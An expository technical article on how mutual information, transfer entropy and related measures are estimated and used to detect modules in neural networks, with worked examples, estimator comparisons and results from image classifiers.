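# Mutual information and transfer entropy for identifying modular structure in neural networks

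## What the method looks for, and the quantities it uses

Researchers use mutual information and transfer entropy, two measures from information theory, to find out whether an artificial neural network contains modules, which are groups of units that work together on a function and depend less on units outside the group. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Transfer entropy is the amount by which one variable's past improves the prediction of another's future, beyond what the second variable's own past already gives. The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers use both measures to work out which parts of a brain act together and which part influences which.

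Training a neural network adjusts all its numerical weights together to improve its output. Nobody assigns some weights to grammar and others to arithmetic, and such a division may not exist. If it does, engineers could analyse and debug one part at a time, or reuse a part for a new task. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) describe these benefits in *Clustering units in neural networks*, but acknowledge that how to define and measure modularity is still an open problem.

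### Three things people mean by "module"

Part of the trouble is that the word covers three different things.

A structural module is a set of units densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest of the network. The weights define these connections, so a module can be found without running the network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) used this approach on image classifiers. It compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones, and with copies of the trained networks whose weights were shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copies control for the clustering that any unevenness in the weights produces by itself. Trained networks were typically more clustered than the random ones, and often more clustered than the shuffled ones.

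A functional module is a group of units whose activity varies together as the inputs change, whether or not the units are directly connected. Neuroscientists call this kind of statistical dependence functional connectivity, and mutual information is one way to measure it.

A module can also be defined by a task, as the part of the network that the task needs. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looks for such modules directly, by learning a mask that picks out the subset of weights that implements a given function. Confusingly, the paper calls these "functional" modules too. It criticizes earlier work on the grounds that clusters in the wiring or in the activity statistics may not correspond to any division of labour.

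A network can be modular in one of these three senses without being modular in the others. Lange and colleagues cite an experiment by Béna and Goodman in which even extremely sparse wiring between modules did not always keep their functions separate. Lange and colleagues also doubt that strict separation is the right thing to look for, since knowing what an object is helps in locating it, and vice versa. Information measures provide direct evidence only for the second sense. Establishing the third also requires intervening on the network.

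### Segregation and integration in the brain

The approach grew out of a puzzle about how the cortex can have areas with specialized anatomy and physiology while perception and behaviour draw on many of them at once. Neuroscientists call the specialization segregation and the combined use of many areas integration. *A measure for brain complexity* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1994) defines a system as segregated to the extent that its small subsets are statistically independent, and integrated to the extent that its large subsets are dependent. The paper's measure, neural complexity, is high when a system is both segregated and integrated, and low when its components are either completely independent or completely dependent. In the paper's simulations of cortical areas, high values occurred with strong local connections that bound cells into groups, patchy connections between the groups,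 and many two-way links.

*Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* recounts how Tononi and Sporns later started from random networks, repeatedly made small changes to the wiring, and selected the versions with higher neural complexity. The networks became modular, like the wiring that anatomists had mapped in cats and macaques. Selecting for complexity can therefore produce modules, but a system with a high score doesn't necessarily have them. In *Network attributes for segregation and integration in the human brain*, Sporns writes that tightly connected communities of regions support segregation, and hubs that link the communities support integration.

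### The parts of an artificial network

All these measures need variables whose values change, and an artificial network has several candidates. The smallest is the hidden unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Units are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from the one before, and the layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers. Values pass through a feedforward network once, while in a recurrent network some connections loop back, so a unit's value at one step depends on values from the previous step. This gives the recurrent network a history, roughly as a brain has.

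Large language models use a design called the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes text by generating one token, appending it to the existing text, and running again. Each layer contains multiple attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current position, then brings over a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. Some transformers also contain small sub-networks called experts, and a routing step activates only a few of them for each token.

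A hidden unit's value is a single number, but an attention head outputs a vector with many entries, which must be reduced to one number before heads can be treated as units. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez et al., 2026) treats heads as the units of a language model. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the procedure, which takes the length (norm) of each head's output vector at every token. The resulting numbers, one per head per token over a run of generated text, are used in place of a brain recording. With this measure, two heads that write quite different content look identical if the lengths of their vectors rise and fall together.

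In an ablation, researchers remove or silence a unit, for example by setting its output to zero, and rerun the network to see what gets worse. Some papers call this a knockout or a lesion. Unlike mutual information, which describes the network's undisturbed activity, an ablation is an experiment on the network.

### Entropy, mutual information and their relatives

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

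$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which matches the one yes-or-no question needed to learn how it landed. Two independent fair coins have a joint entropy, $H(X,Y)$, of 2 bits.

Now link the coins. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, use a pair in which each coin is fair by itself but the two tend to match: both heads 40% of the time, both tails 40%, and each of the two mismatches 10%. The joint entropy drops to 1.72 bits (the tutorial prints 1.73). The missing 0.28 bits are the mutual information:

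$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. For these coins it is 0.72 bits. The example gives a sense of scale, because the mutual information is only a little more than a quarter of a bit even though seeing one coin lets an observer call the other correctly four times out of five.

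Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It also detects relationships that ordinary correlation misses. If $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $Y$ is its square, their correlation is zero, but their mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about $Y$. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't be used to tell which variable influences the other. Timme and Lapish point out that finding 0.05 bits of mutual information between two neurons shows only that their activities are somewhat related, not whether one excites or inhibits the other.

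A third variable can change the picture, and conditional mutual information takes it into account:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid Y,Z).$$

Conditioning on a third variable can lower or raise the mutual information between two others. Suppose three coins always land the same. Any two of them share 1 bit, but given the third they share nothing, because the third coin already determines both. Conditioning has the same effect when one unit drives two others that have no connection between them. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, warns that a map of pairwise mutual information would then show a link between the two driven units that doesn't exist. Mutual information rises instead if two coins are independent and a third shows heads exactly when at least one of them does. The first two share 0 bits, but given the third they share 0.19 bits. *A framework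 for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) attributes the drop to redundant information and the rise to synergy. Transfer entropy is also a conditional mutual information, with its variables ordered in time.

For a whole group there is total correlation, the gap between the units' separate entropies and their joint entropy:

$$TC(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

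With two variables, total correlation reduces to mutual information. Neuroscience papers also call it integration, and other fields call it multi-information. Varley gives the example of ten elements that cycle in step through eight states. Each element has an entropy of 3 bits, so the individual entropies sum to 30 bits. The whole system visits only eight configurations, so its joint entropy is 3 bits and its total correlation is 30 − 3 = 27 bits.

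### What pairs leave out

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two independent fair bits, and let $Z$ be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR for short. There are four equally likely cases:

| X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If $X$ is 0, only the first two rows remain, and $Z$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of the last two rows if $X$ is 1. Knowing $X$ therefore removes none of the uncertainty about $Z$, so $I(X;Z) = 0$. By the same reasoning, $I(Y;Z) = 0$. But $X$ and $Y$ together determine $Z$, so $I(X,Y;Z) = 1$ bit. The two inputs are also independent by construction, so every pair of variables shares 0 bits, even though any two determine the third.

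Total correlation does detect the dependence. It equals 1 bit, because the three separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits. *From statistical mechanics to information theory* (2010), a set of lecture notes on biophysics, uses the same triple to show why pairwise mutual information needs to be generalised.

This is a problem for finding modules, because the usual procedure scores each pair of units and then groups the units that score high together. Three hidden units in an XOR relation would appear unrelated. The procedure uses pairs anyway because there are far fewer of them than larger groups. A set of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs but more than 166 million triples, and groups larger than that are too numerous to score.

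Lange and colleagues, whose own method works on pairs, admit the problem in a footnote and call such cases "pathological". In a real network the pairwise scores will seldom be exactly zero, because uneven inputs are enough to change them. If $X$ is 1 three quarters of the time instead of half, $Y$ and $Z$ already share 0.19 bits. That score is still far too low, since $X$ and $Y$ together give the full bit about $Z$.

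Some evidence from brains suggests that the milder form is common. In *Multivariate Information Theory Uncovers Synergistic Subsystems of the Human Cerebral Cortex*, Varley, Pope and colleagues (2022) divided the cortex into 200 regions and used brain scans of people at rest to study small, randomly sampled groups of regions. Synergy, the information available only from reading several regions jointly, outweighed redundancy in about 0.4% of the ten-region groups, which would be some 90 trillion of all possible groups that size. Pairs of regions that often appeared together in such groups tended to have weak functional connectivity, so a pairwise map would have missed them. But the estimates assumed normally distributed data and were calculated from pairwise correlations. These are all zero in a true XOR, so this method would have missed it too. The finding therefore applies to groups with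 weak pairwise links and doesn't show how many groups have none.

Neural complexity doesn't suffer from this particular blindness. In the form that Varley gives, for a system $X$ of $n$ units,

$$C_N(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor} \big\langle I(X^k;\, X^{-k}) \big\rangle,$$

where $X^k$ is a group of $k$ units, $X^{-k}$ is all the rest, and the angle brackets mean an average over every group of that size. In words: split the system in two in every possible way, average the mutual information between the two sides for each size of split, and add up the averages. With three units the only possible split is one against two, which makes the sum easy to do by hand.

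| Three fair coins | Any pair | Any pair, given the third | Total correlation | Neural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always identical | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*All values in bits.*

Three copies of one coin and three coins in an XOR relation get the same score in the last column. Yet any of the copies can replace the others, while a coin in the XOR system gives information about another only when combined with the third. Riedl and Rosas object to the word "integration" because of this ambiguity. They argue that it conflates parts that are alike with parts that complement each other.

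Neural complexity also gives a single number for the whole system, so it doesn't show where one module ends and the next begins. Integrated information (Φ), a later family of measures, adds a search for that boundary. With either measure, the number of possible splits grows quickly with the number of units. Twenty units can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways. Every term in the sum also requires the joint probabilities of many units. We can write these down for coins, but for a trained network we have to estimate them from a finite record of its activity.

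## From a network's activity to an estimate of information

A recording of a trained network's activity is a table of numbers, with one row per input and one column per unit. Before calculating an entropy from it, researchers have to decide what counts as a unit, what number goes in each cell, which inputs to use, and whether the order of the rows matters. Different choices can produce different modules from the same network.

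### Units, values, inputs and time

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) treats each layer as a single variable. Mutual information stays the same when a variable goes through a one-to-one transformation, so two layers with the same information about the input count as equal even if their neurons respond to entirely different features. Treating layers this way is convenient for following information from one layer to the next, but it can't identify modules within a layer because it doesn't distinguish the layer's parts. Using each hidden unit as a variable keeps that detail but requires far more variables.

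Each unit then needs a value. The raw activation loses no information, but it is continuous, which causes the problems described below. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, reduce each hidden unit of a digit classifier to 0 or 1, which discards how strongly the unit responded. The result also depends on the cut-off. In earlier work they had cut at the median, which puts half the values on each side and so gives every unit an entropy of 1 bit. They replaced this with k-means clustering, which here places the cut between the two main clusters of values. Suppose a unit sits near −1 for 90% of images and near 1 for the rest. A cut between the clusters gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A cut at the median falls inside the lower cluster, so it gives 1 bit and groups the rare values near 1 with many near −1. For an attention head, using the length of the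 output vector as the value discards the vector's direction.

The choice of inputs limits how much information a network's activity can carry. If a digit classifier is given only 0s and 1s, in equal numbers, its activity can't carry more than 1 bit about the digit, even if it can also distinguish the other eight. The inputs can also create dependence between units. If the dogs in a set of photographs mostly stand on grass, a unit that responds to dogs and a unit that responds to grass will share information on that set, but might share none on another. Hintze and Adami represent each image by its label alone, so they don't count anything else the hidden units carry about the image, such as slant or stroke thickness.

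Transfer entropy depends on the order of the rows, while mutual information does not. A feedforward classifier keeps nothing from one image to the next, so the order of the images can't serve as a time axis. Its layers have an order, but each unit is active only once per input and so has no past of its own. The time steps of a recurrent network avoid both problems. Generated tokens do too, but each token requires a complete pass through all the layers. A head in layer 2 therefore influences a head in layer 3 within a single step, and if the record has one value per head per token, comparing one step with the next doesn't capture that influence directly.

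### The problem with deterministic networks

A trained network normally produces the same activity every time it gets the same input. Knowing the input $X$ therefore leaves no uncertainty about the activity $T$, so $H(T\mid X)=0$ and

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T\mid X) = H(T).$$

For a continuous value, this entropy is infinite, because each further decimal place takes more yes-or-no questions to determine. For example, if a unit copies an input spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we divide that range into 10 equal bins, the activity falls into each bin with probability 1/10, so the entropy is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. Each tenfold increase in the number of bins adds another 3.32 bits, even though the unit hasn't changed, so 100 bins give 6.64 bits and 1,000 give 9.97.

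Counting only the inputs in the data set makes the mutual information finite but no more useful. Almost any choice of weights gives each of the $n$ distinct inputs a slightly different activity, so $I(X;T)=\log_2 n$. For 4,096 inputs, that is 12 bits both before and after training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes how the result depends on the activation function, the fixed non-linear function in each unit. With tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, the information is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it can lose information and behaves slightly differently.

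The problem is worst when one variable fully determines the other. Two hidden units in the same layer usually don't determine each other, because each computes a different mixture of many inputs. With continuous inputs their mutual information is normally finite, so a pairwise map of units is more reliable than a comparison between a layer and the input. Geiger (2020) notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that information about a class label is also finite. The estimate still depends on bin width.

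### The information-plane dispute

A long argument about how deep networks learn turned on this problem. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good layer keeps what its input reveals about the correct output $Y$ and drops the rest. Formally, it minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets the value of information about the output relative to the cost of keeping information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer as a point with $I(X;T)$ and $I(T;Y)$ as its coordinates, and followed the points through training. They called this plot the information plane.

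Their network had 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible patterns, and tanh layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. They divided each unit's range into 30 bins and repeated the calculation from 50 random starting points. Information about the label rose quickly, then information about the input fell for most of the training. They called this second phase compression, attributed it to the randomness in training, and believed it largely explained the absence of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

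Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) extended a reply from a 2018 conference in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the compression with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, using 100 bins across the range of activity, the compression disappeared from the ReLU layers.

A model with one hidden unit shows why. The unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh. While the weight is small, the values bunch around zero and occupy few bins. As it grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When the weight is very large, nearly all the values are close to −1 or 1, so they occupy two bins and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. Training tends to enlarge the weights, so the estimate for a tanh unit rises and then falls. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so although half the inputs give zero, the values from the other half keep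 spreading over more bins as the weight grows.

Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they trained on the full data set at every step, so the random selection of examples can't be its main cause. Some networks generalised well without compressing. Their tests gave more support to the theory's claim that hidden layers lose information about inputs irrelevant to the task, but this loss happened while the networks were learning the task, not in a later phase.

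Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the tanh curves had to be estimation error, because the true $I(X;T)$ in such a network can't change during training. When they made the bins small enough, the estimate approached 12 bits and stayed there. The coarser bins had measured clustering. Training draws together the activity of inputs from the same class, so more of them fall into the same bin.

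Their remedy was to add random noise to every hidden unit, which makes $I(X;T)$ finite and dependent on how well the noisy activity distinguishes the inputs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 left the number of validation errors at about 50, the same as without noise, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. Compression occurred in some of the noisy networks, and the information always varied with the degree of clustering. Accurate estimates required many samples. For one plot, their theorem required 4 billion, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

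*Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the information still depends on the geometry of the activities when the network has noise. What matters is their spacing relative to the noise instead of the bins. But the noise is at least part of the network, unlike the bins, which exist only in the analysis.

The dispute hasn't produced a general rule about compression. Geiger's review found it less common than expected, and found the evidence against a causal link with generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists results on both sides, including a recent analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a large image classifier. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks whose activations take only two values, which keeps the information finite without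 added bins or noise. It concludes that compression doesn't necessarily indicate better generalisation. For deterministic tanh networks, the curves can no longer be taken to show a loss of information, but Geiger argues that they can still be useful as a record of clustering. Comparisons of modules across layers or stages of training can be misread in the same way, because a binned score can change just because the values have spread out.

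### How the main estimators work

Binning is the simplest estimator. It divides each unit's range into intervals, counts how many inputs fall into each cell of the resulting grid, and uses the frequencies in the formula for mutual information. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship, but the bins must be narrow enough to preserve that shape, and there must be enough inputs to fill the cells. With 10 bins per unit, two units give 100 cells and six give a million.

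The Gaussian formula needs only the correlation $\rho$ between two units:

$$I(X;Y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2).$$

The formula assumes that the two activities jointly follow a normal distribution. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits, and 0.9 gives 1.20 bits. For groups of units, a matrix of covariances replaces $\rho$. The formula gives zero whenever the correlation is zero, so it would miss all 0.92 bits between a variable and its square in the earlier example. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness: small errors in a correlation close to 1 become large errors in the information. A correlation of 0.99 gives 2.83 bits, while 0.999 gives 4.48.

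Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's method of 2004, usually called KSG, uses the distances between data points in place of fixed bins. Plot each input as a point whose coordinates are the activities of the two units. For every point, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Then count the other points that lie closer than this horizontally ($n_x$) and vertically ($n_y$). The estimate is

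$$I(X;Y) \approx \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1) \big\rangle,$$

where $N$ is the number of points, the angle brackets mean an average over all of them, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. If the units are strongly related, points close together horizontally are mostly close together vertically too, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. KSG assumes that the density of points is roughly even within each small neighbourhood. Exact ties, such as the many zeros from ReLU units, violate this assumption, and the method also deteriorates when each variable has many dimensions.

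Neural estimators train a second network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs of activities from shuffled ones. A real pair comes from a single input, and a shuffled pair combines activities from two different inputs. MINE, a well-known example, adjusts the critic $f$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f}].$$

With exact averages, this quantity never exceeds the true mutual information, and the best possible critic makes the two equal. The method assumes that the critic is flexible enough to come close to the best one and that the sample gives accurate averages. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain that the exponential in the second average can let a few extremely rare pairs dominate it, and those pairs will probably never appear in the sample.

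Foresti and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour, critic-based and generative estimators on data whose mutual information they knew. The generative estimators use a diffusion model to learn about the distribution of the data. No type was best in every case. In low dimensions, the nearest-neighbour estimators were more accurate than the critic-based ones and needed less computation. The critic-based estimators did well with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but their estimates fell short when it was high. The generative estimators did better at high values, but tended to overestimate when data were scarce.

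One of their tests resembles the situation in a trained network. They used a trained image network to turn photographs into vectors of 16 numbers, then paired the vectors so that the two in each pair shared only the class of the object. KSG was never off by more than 0.01 nats. Critic-based estimators were almost as accurate on these vectors but failed completely on the uncompressed photographs. The test was fairly easy, because the class was easy to read from the vectors. Still, the results favour KSG over a trained critic for pairs of single hidden units, where each variable is one number.

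Estimates for larger groups of units need more caution. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) reports that its own critic-based estimator tracked true values between 2 and 10 bits most closely on Gaussian data, digit images and text. A simpler variant did about as well on the Gaussian data but worse on images and text, so success on Gaussian data doesn't guarantee success on other data. According to *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025), neural estimators become reliable when the dependence involves only a few underlying dimensions, the critic can represent it, and there are enough data to resolve it. The dependence between two large groups of hidden units may involve more than a few dimensions.

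### What a finite sample can guarantee

Part of the appeal of critics was the prospect of a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information. McAllester and Stratos proved that such a guarantee can't go very high. Suppose a method takes $N$ samples and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, is no greater than the true mutual information with at least 99% probability. If $N$ is at least 50, then with at least 96% probability the number it returns is no greater than

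$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

For 60,000 samples, the limit is 27 nats, or 39 bits. Doubling the number of samples adds only 2 bits, so guaranteeing 100 bits would take nearly $10^{14}$ samples.

The proof relies on mutual information never exceeding the entropy of either variable. It compares a distribution that has a huge number of possible values with a second one that keeps the most common values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of others, so that its entropy is low. In a sample of size $N$, hardly any of the rare values will occur twice under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. A method that must avoid overestimating mutual information has to give a low estimate for the second distribution, and therefore for the first one too.

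McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the proof behind MINE's much more optimistic claim about sample size. Their own theorem limits only estimators with guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimate can exceed this limit if the method assumes a particular distribution or provides no guarantee. They propose a method without a guarantee, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another. The limit can matter for whole layers, though it hardly matters for two units that share a bit or two.

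### Twenty units and 60,000 images

Sampling remains a problem even when every unit is reduced to 0 or 1. The digit classifier that Hintze and Adami studied has 20 hidden units and therefore $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible hidden states. The 60,000 training images can produce fewer than 6% of them. Even if every image produced a different state, the measured entropy would be $\log_2 60{,}000 = 15.87$ bits, whereas 20 independent fair bits have an entropy of 20 bits.

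Hintze and Adami acknowledge this problem but reply that the label has only ten values and therefore at most 3.32 bits of entropy. A trained classifier's hidden layer should need about that much entropy, not the full 20 bits. They measured 3.319 bits, about the entropy of ten equally common states. When they clustered the hidden activity before reducing it to 0s and 1s, they again found about ten groups.

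The measured hidden entropy is more persuasive than the argument from the label. If every image produced a different hidden state, each state would occur with just one label, and counting would give the maximum of 3.32 bits of information about the digit, even if the weights were random. Because the label has low entropy, a lack of data can look like a perfect result. The measured hidden entropy is evidence that this did not happen here, because states scattered over the million possibilities would have given a figure near 15.87 bits. But this is a small network with a ten-way task. A language model has no comparable label, and there is no similar reason to expect its activity to settle into ten states.

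### How much information chance produces

Counting tends to underestimate entropy, because states that never turn up in the sample contribute nothing. The usual approximation for the shortfall, which Hintze and Adami use as a check, is

$$\Delta H \approx \frac{M-1}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

for $M$ possible states and $N$ samples. The joint entropy of two units has the most states and so the largest shortfall. Since mutual information subtracts the joint entropy, it comes out too high. For two unrelated units with 10 bins each and 1,000 inputs, the formula predicts an average score of 0.058 bits, when the true value is zero. With 60,000 inputs the false score falls to 0.001 bits. Researchers can subtract this bias, but only when the samples greatly outnumber the states. For a million states and 60,000 images, the formula gives an entropy shortfall of 12.6 bits, which is far too large to serve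 as a correction.

Shuffled data provide a check that doesn't depend on the formula. The analyst keeps one unit's column as it is, puts the other's values in random order, and recalculates the mutual information. This preserves each unit's distribution but breaks the pairing between them. Over many shuffles, the average score estimates the bias, and the spread shows how high a score chance can produce. The threshold for counting a pair as linked has to take account of the number of pairs. For example, 1,000 unrelated units form about 500,000 pairs, so a threshold that chance exceeds 1% of the time would produce about 5,000 false links.

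The way the data are shuffled determines which explanations a high score rules out. Two units that both respond to the digit 7 will easily score above the chance level obtained by shuffling across all images, even if they have nothing else in common. Shuffling only among images of the same digit preserves that common response and tests for dependence beyond it. In a time-ordered recording, shuffling the rows also destroys any slow drift in a unit's activity, which can make the chance level too low. Shifting one unit's whole record in time relative to the other's avoids this.

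An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much dependence exists without learning. Hintze and Adami note that a randomly initialised classifier transmits little information from input to output. Its hidden units may still share a good deal of information with one another, because they all receive the same pixels and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Only the excess over this level can count as learned structure. Random weights can also give the activities a different spread, so fixed-width bins alone could create a difference between the two networks. Bins that each hold the same number of values remove this effect but, like cutting at the median, they discard the shape of each unit's distribution.

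## Grouping units that share information

Once every pair of units has a score and a chance level, researchers can treat the scores as a graph. Each unit is a node, and the mutual information between two units is the weight of the link between them. A community detection algorithm then searches for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Finally, researchers run the same algorithm on shuffled activity or on an untrained network to check that the groups in the trained network are more distinct.

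### From pairs to groups

For $n$ units, the scores fill an $n \times n$ table. Mutual information is symmetric, so the entries above the diagonal mirror those below it. The diagonal holds each unit's information about itself, and the analyst sets it to zero.

Many studies fill the table with correlations instead. If the activities are roughly normal, the Gaussian formula converts these to bits, giving 1.20 bits for a correlation of either 0.9 or −0.9. Absolute correlation and mutual information then rank the pairs in the same order, but the gaps between pairs differ. A correlation of 0.45 is half of 0.9 but corresponds to only 0.16 bits, about a seventh as much information.

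The usual score for a division into groups is the modularity score, $Q$, which Girvan and Newman devised for networks in general. It is the share of link weight that falls inside the groups, minus the share that would fall there by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^2\right).$$

Here $e_c$ is the fraction of the network's total link weight inside group $c$, and $a_c$ is the fraction of all link ends, counted by weight, that belong to units in the group. If the ends were joined at random, a fraction $a_c^2$ of the weight would be inside the group.

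Suppose there are four units, A, B, C and D. A and B share 1 bit, C and D share 1 bit, and no other pair shares anything. Each pair then holds half the link weight and half the link ends, so $Q = 2 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = 0.5$. Other divisions score lower:

| Division | Share of weight inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
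| Each unit alone | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A with C, B with D | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

$Q$ is only 0.5 even though the two pairs are completely separate. For $m$ separate groups of equal weight, the maximum is $1 - 1/m$, so ten separate pairs would score 0.9. A network can therefore have a higher $Q$ because it has more groups, even if they are no more distinct.

The choice between correlation and mutual information also changes $Q$. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 within each of the two pairs and 0.3 between units in different pairs. With correlations as link weights, $Q$ is 0.10. If we convert the same correlations to mutual information in bits, the weak links become much weaker relative to the strong ones, and $Q$ rises to 0.40. Scores from studies that use correlation therefore can't be compared directly with scores from studies that use mutual information.

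Four units can be divided in only 15 ways, but a layer of 64 units has too many possible divisions to try them all. Lange and colleagues first split the layer repeatedly, keeping only the splits that raise $Q$. They then pick units at random and reconsider each one's group, sometimes accepting a small drop in $Q$ to avoid getting stuck with a poor division. The Louvain algorithm, another common choice, starts with each unit alone and moves units into neighbouring groups whenever that raises $Q$. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Both algorithms determine the number of groups automatically.

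Because the algorithm searches for the best division, it fits accidental patterns and often finds a positive $Q$ in noise. The subtraction in the formula doesn't correct for this search, so a fair test has to maximise $Q$ for the null networks too.

Lange and colleagues also doubt that the formula models chance correctly for this kind of data. It comes from research on networks where any two nodes may or may not be joined, independently of the other links, but correlations are not independent in this way. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62, which corresponds to 0.35 bits of mutual information by the Gaussian formula. Triangles of strong links therefore appear more often than the chance model predicts, even if the three units have no function in common.

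### Scoring a whole group at once

Tononi and colleagues proposed a different score in 1998, the cluster index, which doesn't reduce a group to its pairs. For a candidate group $S$, it divides the total correlation inside the group by the mutual information between the group and all the other units:

$$CI(S) = \frac{TC(S)}{I(S;\,\text{rest})}.$$

A high cluster index means that the units share much more information with one another than with the rest of the network. In the last example, where correlations were 0.9 within pairs and 0.3 between them, A and B have a total correlation of 1.20 bits and share 0.076 bits with the other two units, so their index is 15.8. If we wrongly group A with C, the total correlation is 0.07 bits and the information shared with the rest is 2.34 bits, so the index is 0.03.

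Because total correlation includes dependence that doesn't appear in any pair, the index can detect a group like the XOR triple. But, like neural complexity, it requires estimating joint probabilities for a huge number of possible groups. The division also magnifies errors. Underestimating the 0.076 bits by half would double the index, and the index is infinite for a group that shares no information with the rest.

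A large group can also have a higher total correlation just because it is large. Ten copies of one fair coin have a total correlation of 9 bits, while two copies have 1 bit. In preliminary work, Lange and colleagues tried to compare whole groups of neurons instead of pairs, but the measures they tried were very sensitive to the number of neurons in each group, and they found no obvious way to correct for this. They returned to pairs, partly because Palmer and Makeig had shown that clustering single variables can often recover independent groups.

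### Clusters in image classifiers

Lange and colleagues tested whether the choice of similarity measure affects which units are grouped together. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks differed in how strongly training penalised large weights and in the amount of dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80% and compared the remaining 249 with 500 untrained networks.

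They used four measures of similarity, each with and without a correction for how strongly the units vary. Two are "upstream" measures, which depend on what drives the units. One is the absolute covariance of two units' activity across images, which becomes the absolute correlation after the correction. The other compares how sensitive the two units are to each pixel. The remaining two are "downstream" measures. One compares how a small change in each unit would affect the output, and the other measures how much one unit's effect on the network's error depends on the other unit.

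The upstream measures mostly produced similar groups, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. Two units can respond to the same strokes in an image while one raises the score for "3" and the other lowers the score for "8". An upstream measure would group these units together, but a downstream measure might not. Mutual information between activities is an upstream measure, like covariance, so groups based on it show which units respond to similar things but are a poor guide to which units have similar effects.

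Much of the agreement between the downstream measures already existed in untrained networks, so that part can't be evidence of learned modules. Agreement between the upstream measures appeared only with training. Training also slightly reduced the disagreement between upstream and downstream groups.

Dropout raised $Q$ more than either weight penalty did, while the number of groups hardly changed. Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many units. They attribute the increase to dropout making units behave like near-copies of one another, so that a copy can supply the same information when a unit is silenced. They acknowledge that this has little to do with what people normally mean by a module.

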